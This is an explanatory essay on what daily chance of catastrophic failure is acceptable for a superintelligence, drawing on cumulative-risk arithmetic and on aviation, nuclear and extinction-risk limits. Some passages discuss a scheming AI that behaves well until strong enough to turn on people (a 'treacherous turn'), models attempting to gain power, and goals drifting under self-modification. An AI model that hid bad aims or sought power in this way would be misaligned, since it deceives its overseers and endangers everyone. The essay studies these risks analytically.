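# How small a daily chance of failure should a friendly superintelligence have?

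## The question and the ideas behind it

A friendly superintelligence is an artificial intelligence that is far more capable than people in nearly every field and has aims that are good for them. Nobody has built one, and most writing about the idea concerns whether and how anyone could. A narrower question is what risk to accept if someone succeeds, or comes close. Suppose the system does great good year after year, curing diseases and making poor countries rich, but has a small chance, p, of doing something terrible on any given day. What is the largest p you would accept?

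The answer is an acceptable failure probability, meaning the largest chance of failure, over a stated period, at which it is still right to run the system. Failure means that the system does serious harm. The question doesn't specify how serious, so for now we assume the worst case, the death of everyone. No bridge, vaccine or power station has ever had a zero chance of failure, and anyone who insists on zero has in effect rejected the system without considering what it can do. The difficulty with any daily chance above zero is that the total chance of failure grows the longer the system runs.

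### Friendliness without certainty

The literature usually introduces superintelligence through the idea of an intelligence explosion. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, describes people one day designing a machine that is better than they are at designing AI. That machine improves itself, the improved version is even better at the work, and the cycle repeats until the result is vastly more intelligent than any human. The question of a daily chance of failure does not depend on this scenario, because it would also apply to a system that became superintelligent slowly.

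In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) gave "friendly" its technical sense. A Friendly AI makes plans in the real world, and its actions benefit people and do not harm them. The word describes how the AI acts, so the AI need not feel anything like friendship. In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom later argued for wanting one because it might both avert a catastrophe and use a superintelligence's powers for good.

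Yudkowsky wrote that a perfect Friendly AI "creates zero risk", but he was describing an ideal that ignores tradeoffs, and the same passage imagines perfect software that is twenty lines long. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* he recalls realising, late in 2002, that the AI he had proposed in 1997 would have been fatal, despite his careful arguments for tolerating the risk of going ahead without full knowledge. He concluded that he could have been saved only by refusing to proceed until he knew positively that it was safe.

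Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, say they are not demanding certainty. In *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, on the book's website, they answer no and write, "We approve of society taking justified risks." They explain that a proof covers a model of the world, and the model can be wrong. For example, a proof from a computer's circuit diagram might show that no program can change a certain memory cell, but a program using the rowhammer attack can change it by rapidly rewriting the cells on either side, which disturbs it electrically. MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) made the same general point, starting from "provably secure" encryption.

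The website also includes an objection to the question itself. In this view, the situation is like a car heading for a cliff, so talk of faulty seat belts misses the main danger, which is not a small residual risk that careful people might choose to accept. Anyone who agrees will find the daily question premature, because it assumes a system that mostly works.

The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that 64 per cent of American adults want an immediate pause on advanced AI until the technology is "proven to be safe". If nobody can supply such a proof, the pause would never end. Presumably most respondents meant a looser standard, which amounts to an acceptable probability of failure.

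### What "one in a million" means

Some probabilities are frequencies, which can be estimated by counting past events. Airlines have flown enough flights to do this for fatal accidents, and *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* puts the rate at about one in 16 million flights. Engineers often express such figures as "nines" of reliability. If 99.99999 per cent of flights pass without a fatal accident, that is seven nines, and each further nine cuts the failure rate tenfold. A failure rate of one in a million, which can also be written as 0.000001 or $10^{-6}$, corresponds to six nines. These figures mean little without a unit, such as per day or per second. A machine with six nines of reliability per day fails about once in a million days, while one with six nines per second fails about every eleven and a half days.

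Other probabilities are degrees of belief. Nobody has observed a superintelligence for a million days, so a person who puts its daily failure chance at one in a million is reporting how sure they feel. That person should expect to be wrong about once in a million statements made with the same confidence, and few people are accurate enough to justify that. On Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander argued against readers who resented a survey whose lowest option for the risk from AI was 0.01 per cent. One of them put the chance of human-level AI this century at "maybe 1 in a million or less". Alexander had already described as stupendously overconfident a smaller figure, $10^{-67}$, for the chance that a person could affect AI risk at all.

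Both readings can also apply to the same problem. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) gives the example of a six-sided die. (P(doom) is slang for someone's probability that AI ends in catastrophe.) You have seen three of the die's faces, one with a star and two blank. Going by those faces, the probability of a star on the next roll is one in three. The evidence justifies a confidence of one in six, because you know of one star. The plausibility of a star is four in six, because you can rule out only two faces. The roll itself is chance in the world, which risk analysts call aleatory uncertainty. The hidden faces are uncertainty about the model, which they call epistemic uncertainty.

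Lohn thinks uncertainty about AI catastrophe comes far more from ignorance than from randomness, so a single number hides too much. Two experts might both say 25 per cent. One could mean 25 per cent certainty of catastrophe and 75 per cent certainty of none. The other could mean 0.1 per cent certainty of catastrophe, 0.3 per cent certainty of none, and 99.6 per cent ignorance. The plain question avoids this problem by treating p as known. That is a fair way to find out what chance of failure a person would accept, but a developer with a real system also has to guess p.

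### Predicting a risk and accepting one

Nearly all the famous numbers about AI are predictions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) revisits a 2023 survey in which AI researchers estimated the probability that future advances would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 who answered that question gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The audience at a Harvard event, answering a close variant, gave a mean of 50.5 per cent, though people who attend such an event are not a random sample.

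Nobody can decide whether to go ahead from those figures alone. Someone who predicts 10 per cent may still favour building the system because they think the alternative is worse, and someone who predicts a tenth of one per cent may want a ban. Evidence can show that a prediction was wrong, but it is much less useful for judging a limit, which depends partly on what a person values.

*AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher resigning from the AI company Anthropic, accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed the accusation and put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. Axios explained that researchers inside a lab can use 10 per cent as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about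 something unprecedented. People outside the labs took it as a safety warning, understandably, since almost nobody would accept such odds from a plane, a drug or a reactor.

### Four blanks

Before anyone can set a limit on the chance of failure, they have to settle which failure it covers, over what period, compared with what alternative, and who judges whether the risk is acceptable. In air travel, these are already settled. The failure is an accident that kills people on board, the period is one flight, and the alternative is to drive, take a train or stay at home. Aviation regulators judge the risk, and each passenger then accepts or rejects their judgment by choosing whether to board.

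Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, gives the risk of death as 1 in 30 million per flight, roughly half the 1 in 16 million above. The figures need not conflict, because the first is a passenger's chance of dying and the second is the chance that the flight has a fatal accident, which some passengers may survive.

People disagree about what counts as failure with AI. Axios reports that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance of human extinction at 10 to 20 per cent. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include much more than extinction. In *Quick polls on AGI doom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, readers saw a list of outcomes from artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that matches people in all areas) and picked the mildest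 that they would still call doom. The list ran from a catastrophe of suffering down to a richer but less equal world. Of the 21 who answered, about four in five did not count humanity's loss of control as doom. The median forecast was 15 per cent for mass loss of life and 15 per cent for loss of control without mass loss of life, so counting loss of control as doom could nearly double a person's P(doom), their estimate of its probability.

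Setting a limit per day causes trouble because some risks do not recur. If all the danger lies in switching the system on, a daily limit has no effect after the first day. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, sorts estimates into risks over fifty years, risks over ten years and risks per event. The p in the plain question is a hazard rate, the chance of failure in the next short period given that none has happened yet. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), where failure means an irreversible loss of human control, divides hazard into two kinds. State hazard builds up for every month that a model of a given capability exists. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. A pause in development removes step hazard while it lasts, but state hazard continues. So if the owners of a superintelligence upgrade it twice a year, a limit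 on the daily chance of failure between upgrades leaves out the risk from the upgrades themselves.

Without the system, people go on dying of diseases it would have cured, and the world keeps its background risk, the chance of catastrophe from other causes, such as an engineered pandemic. But the alternative to having the system now may be having a safer version ten years later. A risk that seems worth taking if the system would otherwise never exist can seem reckless if it would only be delayed. In Noetel's survey of 933 Australians, 80 per cent supported a ten-year delay to advanced AI if it cut the chance of catastrophe from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

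Who judges the risk matters because the people who would gain may not be the ones who would bear it. One commenter on the AGI poll called its question equivalent to "What percentage of the worlds population am I willing to kill in expectation?" and thought most answers monstrous. Someone replied that even a 0.01 per cent chance of extinction comes to about a million expected deaths, so by that standard nearly everything would be forbidden, including a system that might save billions. The reply suggested that perhaps the real complaint was about one party deciding alone, and asked whether a United Nations vote would make the risk acceptable. The commenter had said that nobody may "unilaterally decide to roll the dice". In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares similarly criticise people willing to risk every life on the planet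 for a small chance at their own immortality, calling this "mustache-twirling villainy".

A developer would use the acceptable daily chance of failure to decide whether to release a system, or whether to keep a released one running. A regulator would write it into a rule. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes thresholds as a possible tool for deciding when a system needs further assessment or safeguards, and finds it unclear which thresholds would be appropriate. Voters would use the number more bluntly, to judge politicians. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence, which is effectively a limit of zero.

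### The question as pollsters have put it

Published questions mostly ask about a single total chance of failure, not a daily one. *Quick polls on AGI doom* comes closest to asking for a limit: "At what P(doom) is it unacceptable to develop AGI?" The median answer was 1 per cent, but only five to seven people replied, so this is closer to an anecdote than a finding. One commenter said 80 per cent, but had in mind a much milder failure than extinction, in which humanity is no longer in charge but the AGI still helps with poverty and ageing.

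Other questions state fixed odds and require a yes or no answer. *Should we build ASI*, a web page about an imaginary global vote on artificial superintelligence, gives a 90 per cent chance of a utopia without disease and a 10 per cent chance that "every human being on Earth is killed". Half of Noetel's respondents would not accept even a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe in exchange for a solution to climate change and twenty more years of life.

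Some forecasters discuss risk per unit of time. The LessWrong post *The role of epistemic vs aleatory uncertainty* starts from an imaginary AI called SketchyBot, which has a 5 per cent chance of destroying the world if it runs for a month. Its author takes seriously the possibility that advanced systems will be safe by default and yet have a roughly constant risk of turning dangerous each second they are on. A commenter replied that people should estimate the chance of the system ever becoming dangerous, given how long it will run, because they have much better intuitions about that total. The author still preferred "risk per second" because many systems might become dangerous eventually but not on any reasonable timescale, people might want to run a risky system only briefly, and there is time to prepare if most of the danger lies far off.

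The comment may well be right as advice about forecasting, but the author's reply looks stronger for making a decision. As long as somebody can still switch the system off, they can choose each day whether to keep it running, and the risk involved in that choice is the risk of running it for another day.

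## How a daily chance adds up over years

Someone who decides each morning whether to leave the system on is weighing one more day of risk. People who live with it for decades are exposed to the risk of every day, so they care about the cumulative risk, the chance of at least one failure over the whole period. Failure still means the death of everyone, though the arithmetic is the same for smaller harms.

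### The formula

The easiest way to find the cumulative risk is to work out the chance of getting through safely and subtract it from one. If the chance of failure on any day is $p$, the chance of a safe day is $1-p$. Two safe days in a row have a chance of $(1-p) \times (1-p)$, as long as a good first day makes the second neither safer nor more dangerous. For $n$ days the chance is $(1-p)^n$, so the cumulative risk is

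$$R = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

Simply multiplying $p$ by $n$ gives too high an answer. At 1 per cent a day, the product passes 100 per cent on day 101. When $p$ is small, though, $1-p$ is very nearly $e^{-p}$, where $e$ is the constant 2.718, and the formula becomes

$$R \approx 1-e^{-pn}.$$

The total therefore depends almost entirely on the product $pn$. The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, uses the same curve for an AI that speeds up economic growth but may end the human race. He assumes forty years of use and a hazard rate of 1 per cent a year, a figure he admits is made up. The chance of surviving is then $e^{-0.4}$, or 67 per cent, which leaves about a one in three chance of extinction. Few people would guess that from a rate of 1 per cent a year, and a daily chance is even harder to add up intuitively.

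| Daily chance of failure | Total over one year | Total over ten years | Total over a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 31% | 97% | over 99.99% |
| One in 10,000 | 3.6% | 31% | 97% |
| One in 100,000 | 0.36% | 3.6% | 31% |
| One in a million | 0.037% | 0.36% | 3.6% |
| One in ten million | 0.0037% | 0.037% | 0.36% |

The same percentages repeat along the diagonals because a tenth of the daily chance for ten times as long gives the same $pn$. Each extra nine of daily reliability therefore allows ten times as many years at the same cumulative risk. That risk reaches one half after about 19 years at a daily chance of one in 10,000, and after about 1,900 years at one in a million.

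If the chance of failure each day is $p$, the average wait for a failure is $1/p$ days. At one in 10,000, that is about 27 years, though there is a 63 per cent chance that the failure comes sooner. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) applies the same rule to human lives. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have roughly a 0.07 per cent chance of dying in any year. If medicine could hold everyone at that rate permanently, average remaining life would be $1/0.0007$, or about 1,400 years.

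The formula also works backwards. To keep the total over $n$ days down to $R$, the daily chance can be at most

$$p = 1-(1-R)^{1/n},$$

which is close to $R/n$ when $R$ is small. A total of 1 per cent over a century, which has 36,525 days, allows about 2.75 in ten million a day, or one in 3.6 million. Someone content with 10 per cent over a century could allow about one in 350,000. The length of the period matters as much as the percentage, and 1 per cent over ten thousand years allows only about one in 360 million a day.

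In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) applies the same formula to a billion years, using centuries in place of days. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the risk of extinction would have to stay below two in a million per century. That is about one in 20 billion a day, so a daily limit that looks strict over a century would be far too loose over a billion years.

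### Many copies and fast systems

A developer might well run many copies of a superintelligence at once. If a thousand copies each have an independent one-in-a-million chance of failing on any day, running them all for one day carries as much risk as running one copy for a thousand days. The chance of at least one failure in a year is then 31 per cent, compared with 0.037 per cent for a single copy.

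Copies of the same system are unlikely to fail independently, however, because they share the same training and flaws. If a situation that makes one copy fail makes all of them fail, and they all meet it at the same time, a thousand copies are no more likely to produce a failure than one. Real copies presumably fall somewhere between full independence and this case. Where a single copy could do only limited damage, shared flaws may be a greater worry than independent failures, because a thousand copies failing together could cause harm that one could not.

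The faster a system makes decisions, the more reliable each one must be to keep the same daily chance of failure. If a system makes $k$ decisions a day and each has a chance $q$ of causing a failure, the daily chance is roughly $kq$. At a billion decisions a day, a daily limit of one in a million requires $q$ to be no more than about $10^{-15}$, which is fifteen nines of reliability. Simple testing can't establish whether a system is that reliable.

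An average chance per decision also hides how much the chance varies between decisions. A language model may give only safe answers in a small trial and then reveal dangerous information once it is handling billions of requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Erik Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates, for each request, the probability that the model will produce the unwanted behaviour. The largest of these probabilities grow predictably with the number of requests, so the researchers could forecast failures at up to a thousand times the volume they had tested. The failures included help with making dangerous chemicals and attempts by the model to gain power, which are far milder than extinction. But the result suggests that much of the risk comes from a few unusual requests, and that a busier system will receive more of them.

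### When the days are not independent

The table assumes that the days are independent, meaning that how one day goes has no bearing on the next. David Krueger, the AI researcher who invented SketchyBot, made the same assumption when he claimed that if one month of SketchyBot has a 5 per cent chance of destroying the world, five years of it have a chance of $1-0.95^{60}$, or about 95 per cent. He withdrew the claim in his LessWrong post, writing that the calculation works only if the whole 5 per cent is chance in the world, like a fresh throw of the dice every month. Some of it is surely uncertainty about the model, because nobody knows what kind of system SketchyBot is.

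His example has two possible worlds. In the lucky one SketchyBot is completely safe, and in the unlucky one it destroys everything on the first day. If someone gives the unlucky world a 5 per cent probability, the total risk never exceeds 5 per cent however long they run SketchyBot, because surviving the first day tells them that they are in the lucky world.

Commenters revised Krueger's distinction by pointing out that chance in the world does not always compound. One imagined an AI whose values come out either good or bad when it is first switched on, with odds of 95 to 5. That is real randomness, but it happens only once, so the chance of being dead is 5 per cent after a month and still 5 per cent after a decade. Running more copies of the same AI makes no difference. Another commenter identified independence from one month to the next as the property Krueger had been looking for.

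A commenter who works in site reliability, the job of keeping large computer services running, described a pattern between the two. Some faults, such as a broken part or a cosmic ray that corrupts a chip, arrive at a steady rate, but most trouble comes just after somebody turns on new hardware or new code. If SketchyBot followed this pattern, nearly all of its 5 per cent risk would come in its first moments, and leaving it on for five years would add very little.

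Risk can also compound when the AI's behaviour involves no randomness. A commenter replying to Krueger imagined an AI with perfectly good aims that still has adversarial examples, meaning inputs that make it go badly wrong. Suppose 1 per cent of all possible questions are like this, a figure the commenter called far too high. Each question's effect is already fixed, but nobody knows which questions are dangerous, so each new one carries a separate 1 per cent risk. The chance of having hit a bad one is 63 per cent after 100 questions and 95 per cent after 300. Krueger accepted the point.

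Engineers face a mix of the two kinds of uncertainty in buildings and bridges. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) give the example of wind in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*. Wind is random, but engineers know its long-run pattern only from past records, so their description of the randomness is partly guesswork.

Li and colleagues illustrate the mixture with a structure that fails when its load exceeds its strength. The strength averages 50 units with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 10, and the load averages 20 with a standard deviation of 4. The chance of failure is then 0.27 per cent. If the average load is really 25, the chance is 1 per cent, nearly four times as much. An engineer who isn't sure of the average load has a range of failure probabilities instead of one. Li and colleagues recommend one method that keeps two layers apart. The inner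 layer holds the chance of failure if a given model is true, and the outer layer holds the weight each model deserves. New evidence changes the outer layer. They warn that blending the layers can seriously bias the answer.

Whether an uncertainty is epistemic or aleatory can depend on who is assessing it. *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) calls an uncertainty epistemic if the person building the model sees a way to reduce it, and aleatory if not. By that test, the dangerous questions in the adversarial example are aleatory for an ordinary user and epistemic for a researcher with tools for finding them. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford-Smith, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) argues that machine-learning researchers discuss the distinction incoherently, because two categories cannot cover all the quantities they care about. When adding up a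 daily risk, it is probably safer to ignore the labels and ask whether a day without failure should change your estimate of the next day's risk.

### Two people who agree about the first day

Suppose Ana and Ben both put the chance that a new system fails on its first day at 0.05 per cent, or one in 2,000. Ana thinks the system has the same independent chance of failing every day, so her hazard rate stays at 0.05 per cent for ever. Ben is 95 per cent sure that the system is perfectly safe, but thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that it has a 1 per cent chance of failing each day. His figure for the first day is 5 per cent of 1 per cent, the same as Ana's.

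| Days run | Ana's total risk | Ben's total risk | Ben's belief that the system is dangerous, if every day has been quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 0.05% | 4.95% |
| 30 | 1.5% | 1.3% | 3.7% |
| 100 | 4.9% | 3.2% | 1.9% |
| 365 | 17% | 4.9% | 0.13% |
| 3,650 | 84% | 5.0% | close to zero |

Ana and Ben give almost the same chance of a catastrophe within a month. Over ten years, Ana thinks the chance is 84 per cent and Ben thinks it is 5 per cent. If Ben multiplied his two numbers together at the start and compounded the result, he would wrongly get Ana's figure. Li and colleagues warn about this error, which Krueger had made.

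Ben's total can't exceed 5 per cent because he gives only a 5 per cent chance that the system is dangerous, and only a dangerous system can fail. His belief that it is dangerous falls as days pass without a failure. Among 10,000 systems that look just like this one, 500 would be dangerous and 9,500 safe. After 100 days, about 317 of the dangerous ones would have failed. Of the 9,683 systems that had not failed, 183 would be dangerous, or 1.9 per cent. Ben's chance of failure for the next day would therefore have dropped from 0.05 per cent to 0.019 per cent. The drop reflects what Ben has learned about which kind of system he probably has, not any change in the system's safety.

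Most people would be less definite than either of them and would spread their belief over many possible hazard rates. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders*, a paper about how people value delayed rewards, gives a rule for this and credits it to a researcher named Sozou. An animal that stores food may lose it to raiders. If the hazard rate is constant, the chance that the food is still there falls exponentially, as in Ana's case. If the animal does not know the rate, it should weight each possible rate by how probable that rate is. For one smooth spread of rates, in which low ones are likelier than high ones, the chance of survival after time $t$ comes out as exactly

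$$\frac{1}{1+kt},$$

where $k$ is the average rate. With Ana's 0.05 per cent a day as the average, the cumulative risk is 15 per cent after one year, 65 per cent after ten and 95 per cent after a century. So this person starts out close to Ana and then falls behind her, but with no ceiling like Ben's.

### Quiet days and systems that wait

Ben's comfort after 100 quiet days depends on the assumption that dangerous systems give themselves away at random, as a broken machine does. But a system with bad aims and enough intelligence to plan might behave perfectly until it was strong enough to get away with behaving badly. Writers on AI call this a treacherous turn. If every dangerous system waited at least 100 days, all 500 of them would still be quiet on day 100, and Ben should still think there is a 5 per cent chance that his is dangerous.

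Ben may not know which kind of danger to expect. Suppose 250 of the 500 dangerous systems fail at random and 250 wait. After 100 quiet days, about 92 of the random ones remain, along with all 250 that wait. Ben's belief that the system is dangerous has then fallen to about 3.5 per cent, compared with 1.9 per cent if all 500 failed at random. After a year it is about 2.6 per cent, and it barely changes after that, because nearly all the systems that fail at random have already failed.

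Krueger did not consider the absence of visible danger strong evidence that an advanced AI is safe, partly because of treacherous turns, but he still called it "a nontrivial amount of evidence". That seems right for the kinds of failure that would show up early. The evidence is weaker still if conditions change, because a year without failure while the system ran a few laboratories reveals little about a year in which it runs a power grid. Ben's ceiling of 5 per cent on the total still holds, since it comes from his starting belief. But if most of the remaining danger comes from failures that would appear only later, he can't treat the risk as past.

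### Risk per second or the chance of ever failing

These examples make the dispute between Krueger, who wanted to estimate risk per second, and the commenter, who preferred the chance of a system ever becoming dangerous, look more even than it did at first. The commenter was right that daily figures are hard to grasp. Few people have an intuition for the difference between a daily chance of one in 100,000 and one in a million, but over a century the chance of failure is 31 per cent in the first case and 3.6 per cent in the second. Ben's view also fits the commenter's question better, because he puts the chance that the system will ever fail at 5 per cent, while his daily figure falls every day.

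For someone with Ana's view, however, the answer to that question is useless. Any constant daily chance of failure, no matter how small, brings the total to 100 per cent in the end, so the chance that a system will "ever" fail doesn't distinguish one that will probably fail within ten years from one that will probably last a million. Krueger's risk per second does distinguish them, and it also gives the risk of a short run. At one in 10,000 a day, the risk of failure is 0.3 per cent over thirty days of help in an emergency and 31 per cent over ten years.

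Thorstad supports Krueger's side with a different argument. He objects to cumulative figures for extinction risk because the people alive now control the risk in their own century and perhaps the next few, but very little after that. By the same reasoning, developers today should answer for the years in which they can still act. A total over a fixed period, such as the next ten years, seems to keep the best of both views, because people can grasp it and it does not keep climbing towards 100 per cent. It still needs a stated guess about how the hazard rate will change, since Ana and Ben would get very different totals from the same daily figure.

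### State risk and step risk

Risk can come from the passage of time (state risk) or from moving into a new situation (step risk). *State vs. step risk*, a topic page on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces this distinction to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and applies it well beyond AI. An asteroid strike is a state risk. If nobody can deflect asteroids, one of a given size is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029, so people have a reason to reduce the risk as soon as possible. A step risk does not generally depend on how long the move takes, and waiting might help or hurt, depending on the case.

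The same page calls AI perhaps the clearest example of a step risk, and Bostrom's 2026 paper starts from a similar picture. He compares the launch to risky surgery for a patient with severe heart disease, and thinks the comparison to Russian roulette is misleading. Without surgery, the patient has a small daily risk of death that keeps adding up, while the operation carries a much larger risk once. The daily risk in this comparison is the risk of living without the system. He grants that the real process may be gradual, with no single moment of launch, but expects his main points to carry over.

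Bostrom's model changes a good deal if the running system also has a daily chance of failure. He puts average remaining life after a successful launch at 1,400 years. A one-in-a-million daily chance of extinction would add about 0.037 percentage points to each person's yearly risk of death and cut that average to about 940 years. A daily chance of one in 10,000 would cut it to 27 years, below the 40 he assumes for the average person without superintelligence. So even a risk-free launch could shorten lives if the state that followed it were dangerous enough.

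A world without superintelligence also has state risks. At an illustrative 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of extinction from other causes is about 9.5 per cent over a century. *Superintelligence 27*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, reports that Bostrom judged these risks to be low next to the step risk from AI, and so thought fast progress in computer hardware was broadly undesirable. Kenzi Amodei objected by pointing to the Great Filter, the idea that something prevents nearly all life from growing into a civilisation that could be seen across space. If that obstacle lies ahead of us and isn't AI, the present may be more dangerous than it looks.

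For a real system both kinds of risk probably apply. If there are $m$ upgrades, each with a step risk $s$, and $n$ days of running, each with a daily chance $p$, and all of them are independent, the total is

$$R = 1-(1-s)^m(1-p)^n.$$

If a system meets a limit of a one-in-a-million chance of failure per day, its chance of failure from daily operation over ten years is about 0.36 per cent. If its owners also upgrade it twice a year, with a 0.5 per cent risk of failure each time, the chance of failure from the twenty upgrades is about 9.5 per cent.

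Upgrades could also come much faster than twice a year if the system rewrote itself. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* announced research by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff on "tiling" agents, which approve building successors very like themselves, with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats. Yudkowsky wanted this because, he argued, any independent chance of the goals going wrong at each rewrite adds up to near certainty over a billion rewrites. Even a chance of one in a billion per rewrite adds up to 63 per cent. He hoped that a system could prove each change safe from the same set of axioms. The axioms might still be wrong, but that single shared risk would not grow with the number of rewrites.

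Critics on LessWrong doubted that the risks would be independent. One argued that a later generation of the system might find and repair an early mistake. The reply was that a mistake in the part that judges changes could stop the system from recognising it, or lead the system to add more. Another critic said that such a flaw is either there or not. Ten clean rewrites would then make a large flaw less likely, as Ben's quiet days do, but would barely change the probability of a flaw that shows up once in a billion rewrites.

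A system that risks failure at every rewrite is not certain to fail eventually if the risk shrinks fast enough. If the first rewrite carries a 1 per cent risk and each later one carries half the risk of the one before, the total risk stays below 2 per cent, however many rewrites there are. If the risks are instead 1 per cent, 1/2 per cent, 1/3 per cent, 1/4 per cent and so on, the total risk approaches 100 per cent, though it would take about $10^{30}$ rewrites to reach 50 per cent. One participant in the discussion suggested a general approach of giving the system a quality score between 0 and 1, where 0 means catastrophe, and requiring that no change lower the expected score. The chance of never reaching 0 is then at least as high as the current score, so a system that starts at 0.99 has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever failing. A sceptic replied that this mostly restates the goal, since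 nobody had said what the score would measure or how to keep it from falling.

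## Limits borrowed from aviation, nuclear power and physics

The formula for cumulative risk converts a limit from one period to another, but someone still has to choose the limit. People usually start from industries that have been choosing numerical limits for decades, such as aviation, nuclear power and safety electronics. A few people have tried to extend these limits to human extinction. In this section, "failure" means the harm that each limit covers, which ranges from one person's death to human extinction.

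### A maximum rate for each severity

Engineers usually sort possible failures by how much harm each would do and set lower limits for the worse ones. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses four levels for large aircraft, each with a limit a hundred times lower than the one before. A minor failure, such as one that gives the crew slightly more work, may occur up to once in 1,000 flight-hours. The limit is once in 100,000 hours for a major failure, which cuts safety margins and may injure someone, and once in 10 million for a hazardous one, which could kill a few of the people on board. For a catastrophic failure, which prevents the aircraft from flying on and landing safely, it is once in a billion hours. The FAA's current guidance, *AC 25.1309-1B*, covers how to calculate the average probability of a failure per flight-hour for a new design.

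Engineers call a one-in-a-billion failure "extremely improbable". ASTM's *F3230-21* (2021), an industry standard, defines this as an event that nobody expects during the combined working lives of all aircraft of one type. An "extremely remote" event will probably never happen to a single aircraft but might happen a few times across the whole fleet.

The one-in-a-billion limit is less strict than it looks because it applies to each cause of disaster separately. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the target for all of an aircraft's systems together is less than one accident in 10 million flight-hours. If a typical large aircraft has 100 possible failures that could each cause a fatal accident, each failure is allowed a hundredth of that total, or one in a billion per flight-hour. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that fly 60,000 hours each would fly 60 million hours in all.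 At the limit, each failure would have about a 6 per cent chance of ever causing a fatal accident in that fleet, but all 100 together would cause about six.

The international standard IEC 61508 sets a similar scale for safety electronics, such as the circuits that shut down a chemical plant in an emergency. It has four "safety integrity levels", and engineers choose a higher level when a failure would do more damage. For a system that works continuously, the maximum rate of dangerous failures falls from one per 100,000 hours at level 1 to one per 100 million hours at level 4.

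British nuclear regulators set two limits on the risk of death to a member of the public, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024). A risk above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is "broadly acceptable". Between these limits, operators must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means reducing it until the cost of any further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The ALARP rule began with a British workplace safety law of 1974 and has since spread to shipping, aerospace and the American nuclear industry.

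| Limit | As written | Per day | Total over a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, one catastrophic cause | 1 in a billion per flight-hour | 1 in 42 million | 0.09% |
| Aircraft, all such causes together | 1 in 10 million per flight-hour | 1 in 420,000 | 8.4% |
| Safety electronics, level 4 | 1 in 100 million per hour | 1 in 4.2 million | 0.87% |
| Safety electronics, level 1 | 1 in 100,000 per hour | 1 in 4,200 | 99.98% |
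| UK nuclear, unacceptable above | 1 in 10,000 per year | 1 in 3.7 million | 1% |
| UK nuclear, broadly acceptable below | 1 in a million per year | 1 in 365 million | 0.01% |

This section converts hourly limits to daily ones by assuming that the machine runs day and night, as a superintelligence presumably would but no airliner does. A superintelligence that met the standard for a whole aircraft would have an 8.4 per cent chance of failing within a century. Airlines can tolerate that rate because each failure destroys one plane, and investigators then find the cause so that the other planes can be fixed.

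### Russell's figure for extinction

None of these scales covers extinction. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard university textbook on AI, has proposed a limit for it, quoted in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (Whitworth, 2025). He reasons that if an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is one in 10 million a year, an acceptable chance of extinction has to be between one in 100 million and one in a billion a year. That is about 2.7 in 100 billion to 2.7 in a trillion a day, or one in a million to one in 10 million over a century.

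The nuclear figure varies between reports. Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026) reports that he again gave one in 10 million a year, this time as a requirement for European power plants. The columnist Koch reports it as one in a million, but still gives the extinction figure as one in 100 million. Russell's sworn testimony on 2 December 2025, before the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, suggests another source for the extinction figure. According to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he said that the risk should be comparable to or better than the background risk from asteroids "and so on", and that people would accept something closer to one in 100 million a year.

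The physicist Adrian Kent cites the same figure in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), where one in 100 million a year is an estimate of the chance that an asteroid ten kilometres across hits the Earth. So the meltdown comparison may be mainly illustrative, which would explain why the extinction figure stays the same when the nuclear one changes.

Kent describes a common view that a new artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risks nobody can avoid, such as asteroid impacts. The view is appealing because people already live with those risks and hardly think about them. But adding one artificial risk as large as the asteroid risk would leave people facing twice the asteroid risk, and adding ten would leave them facing eleven times as much.

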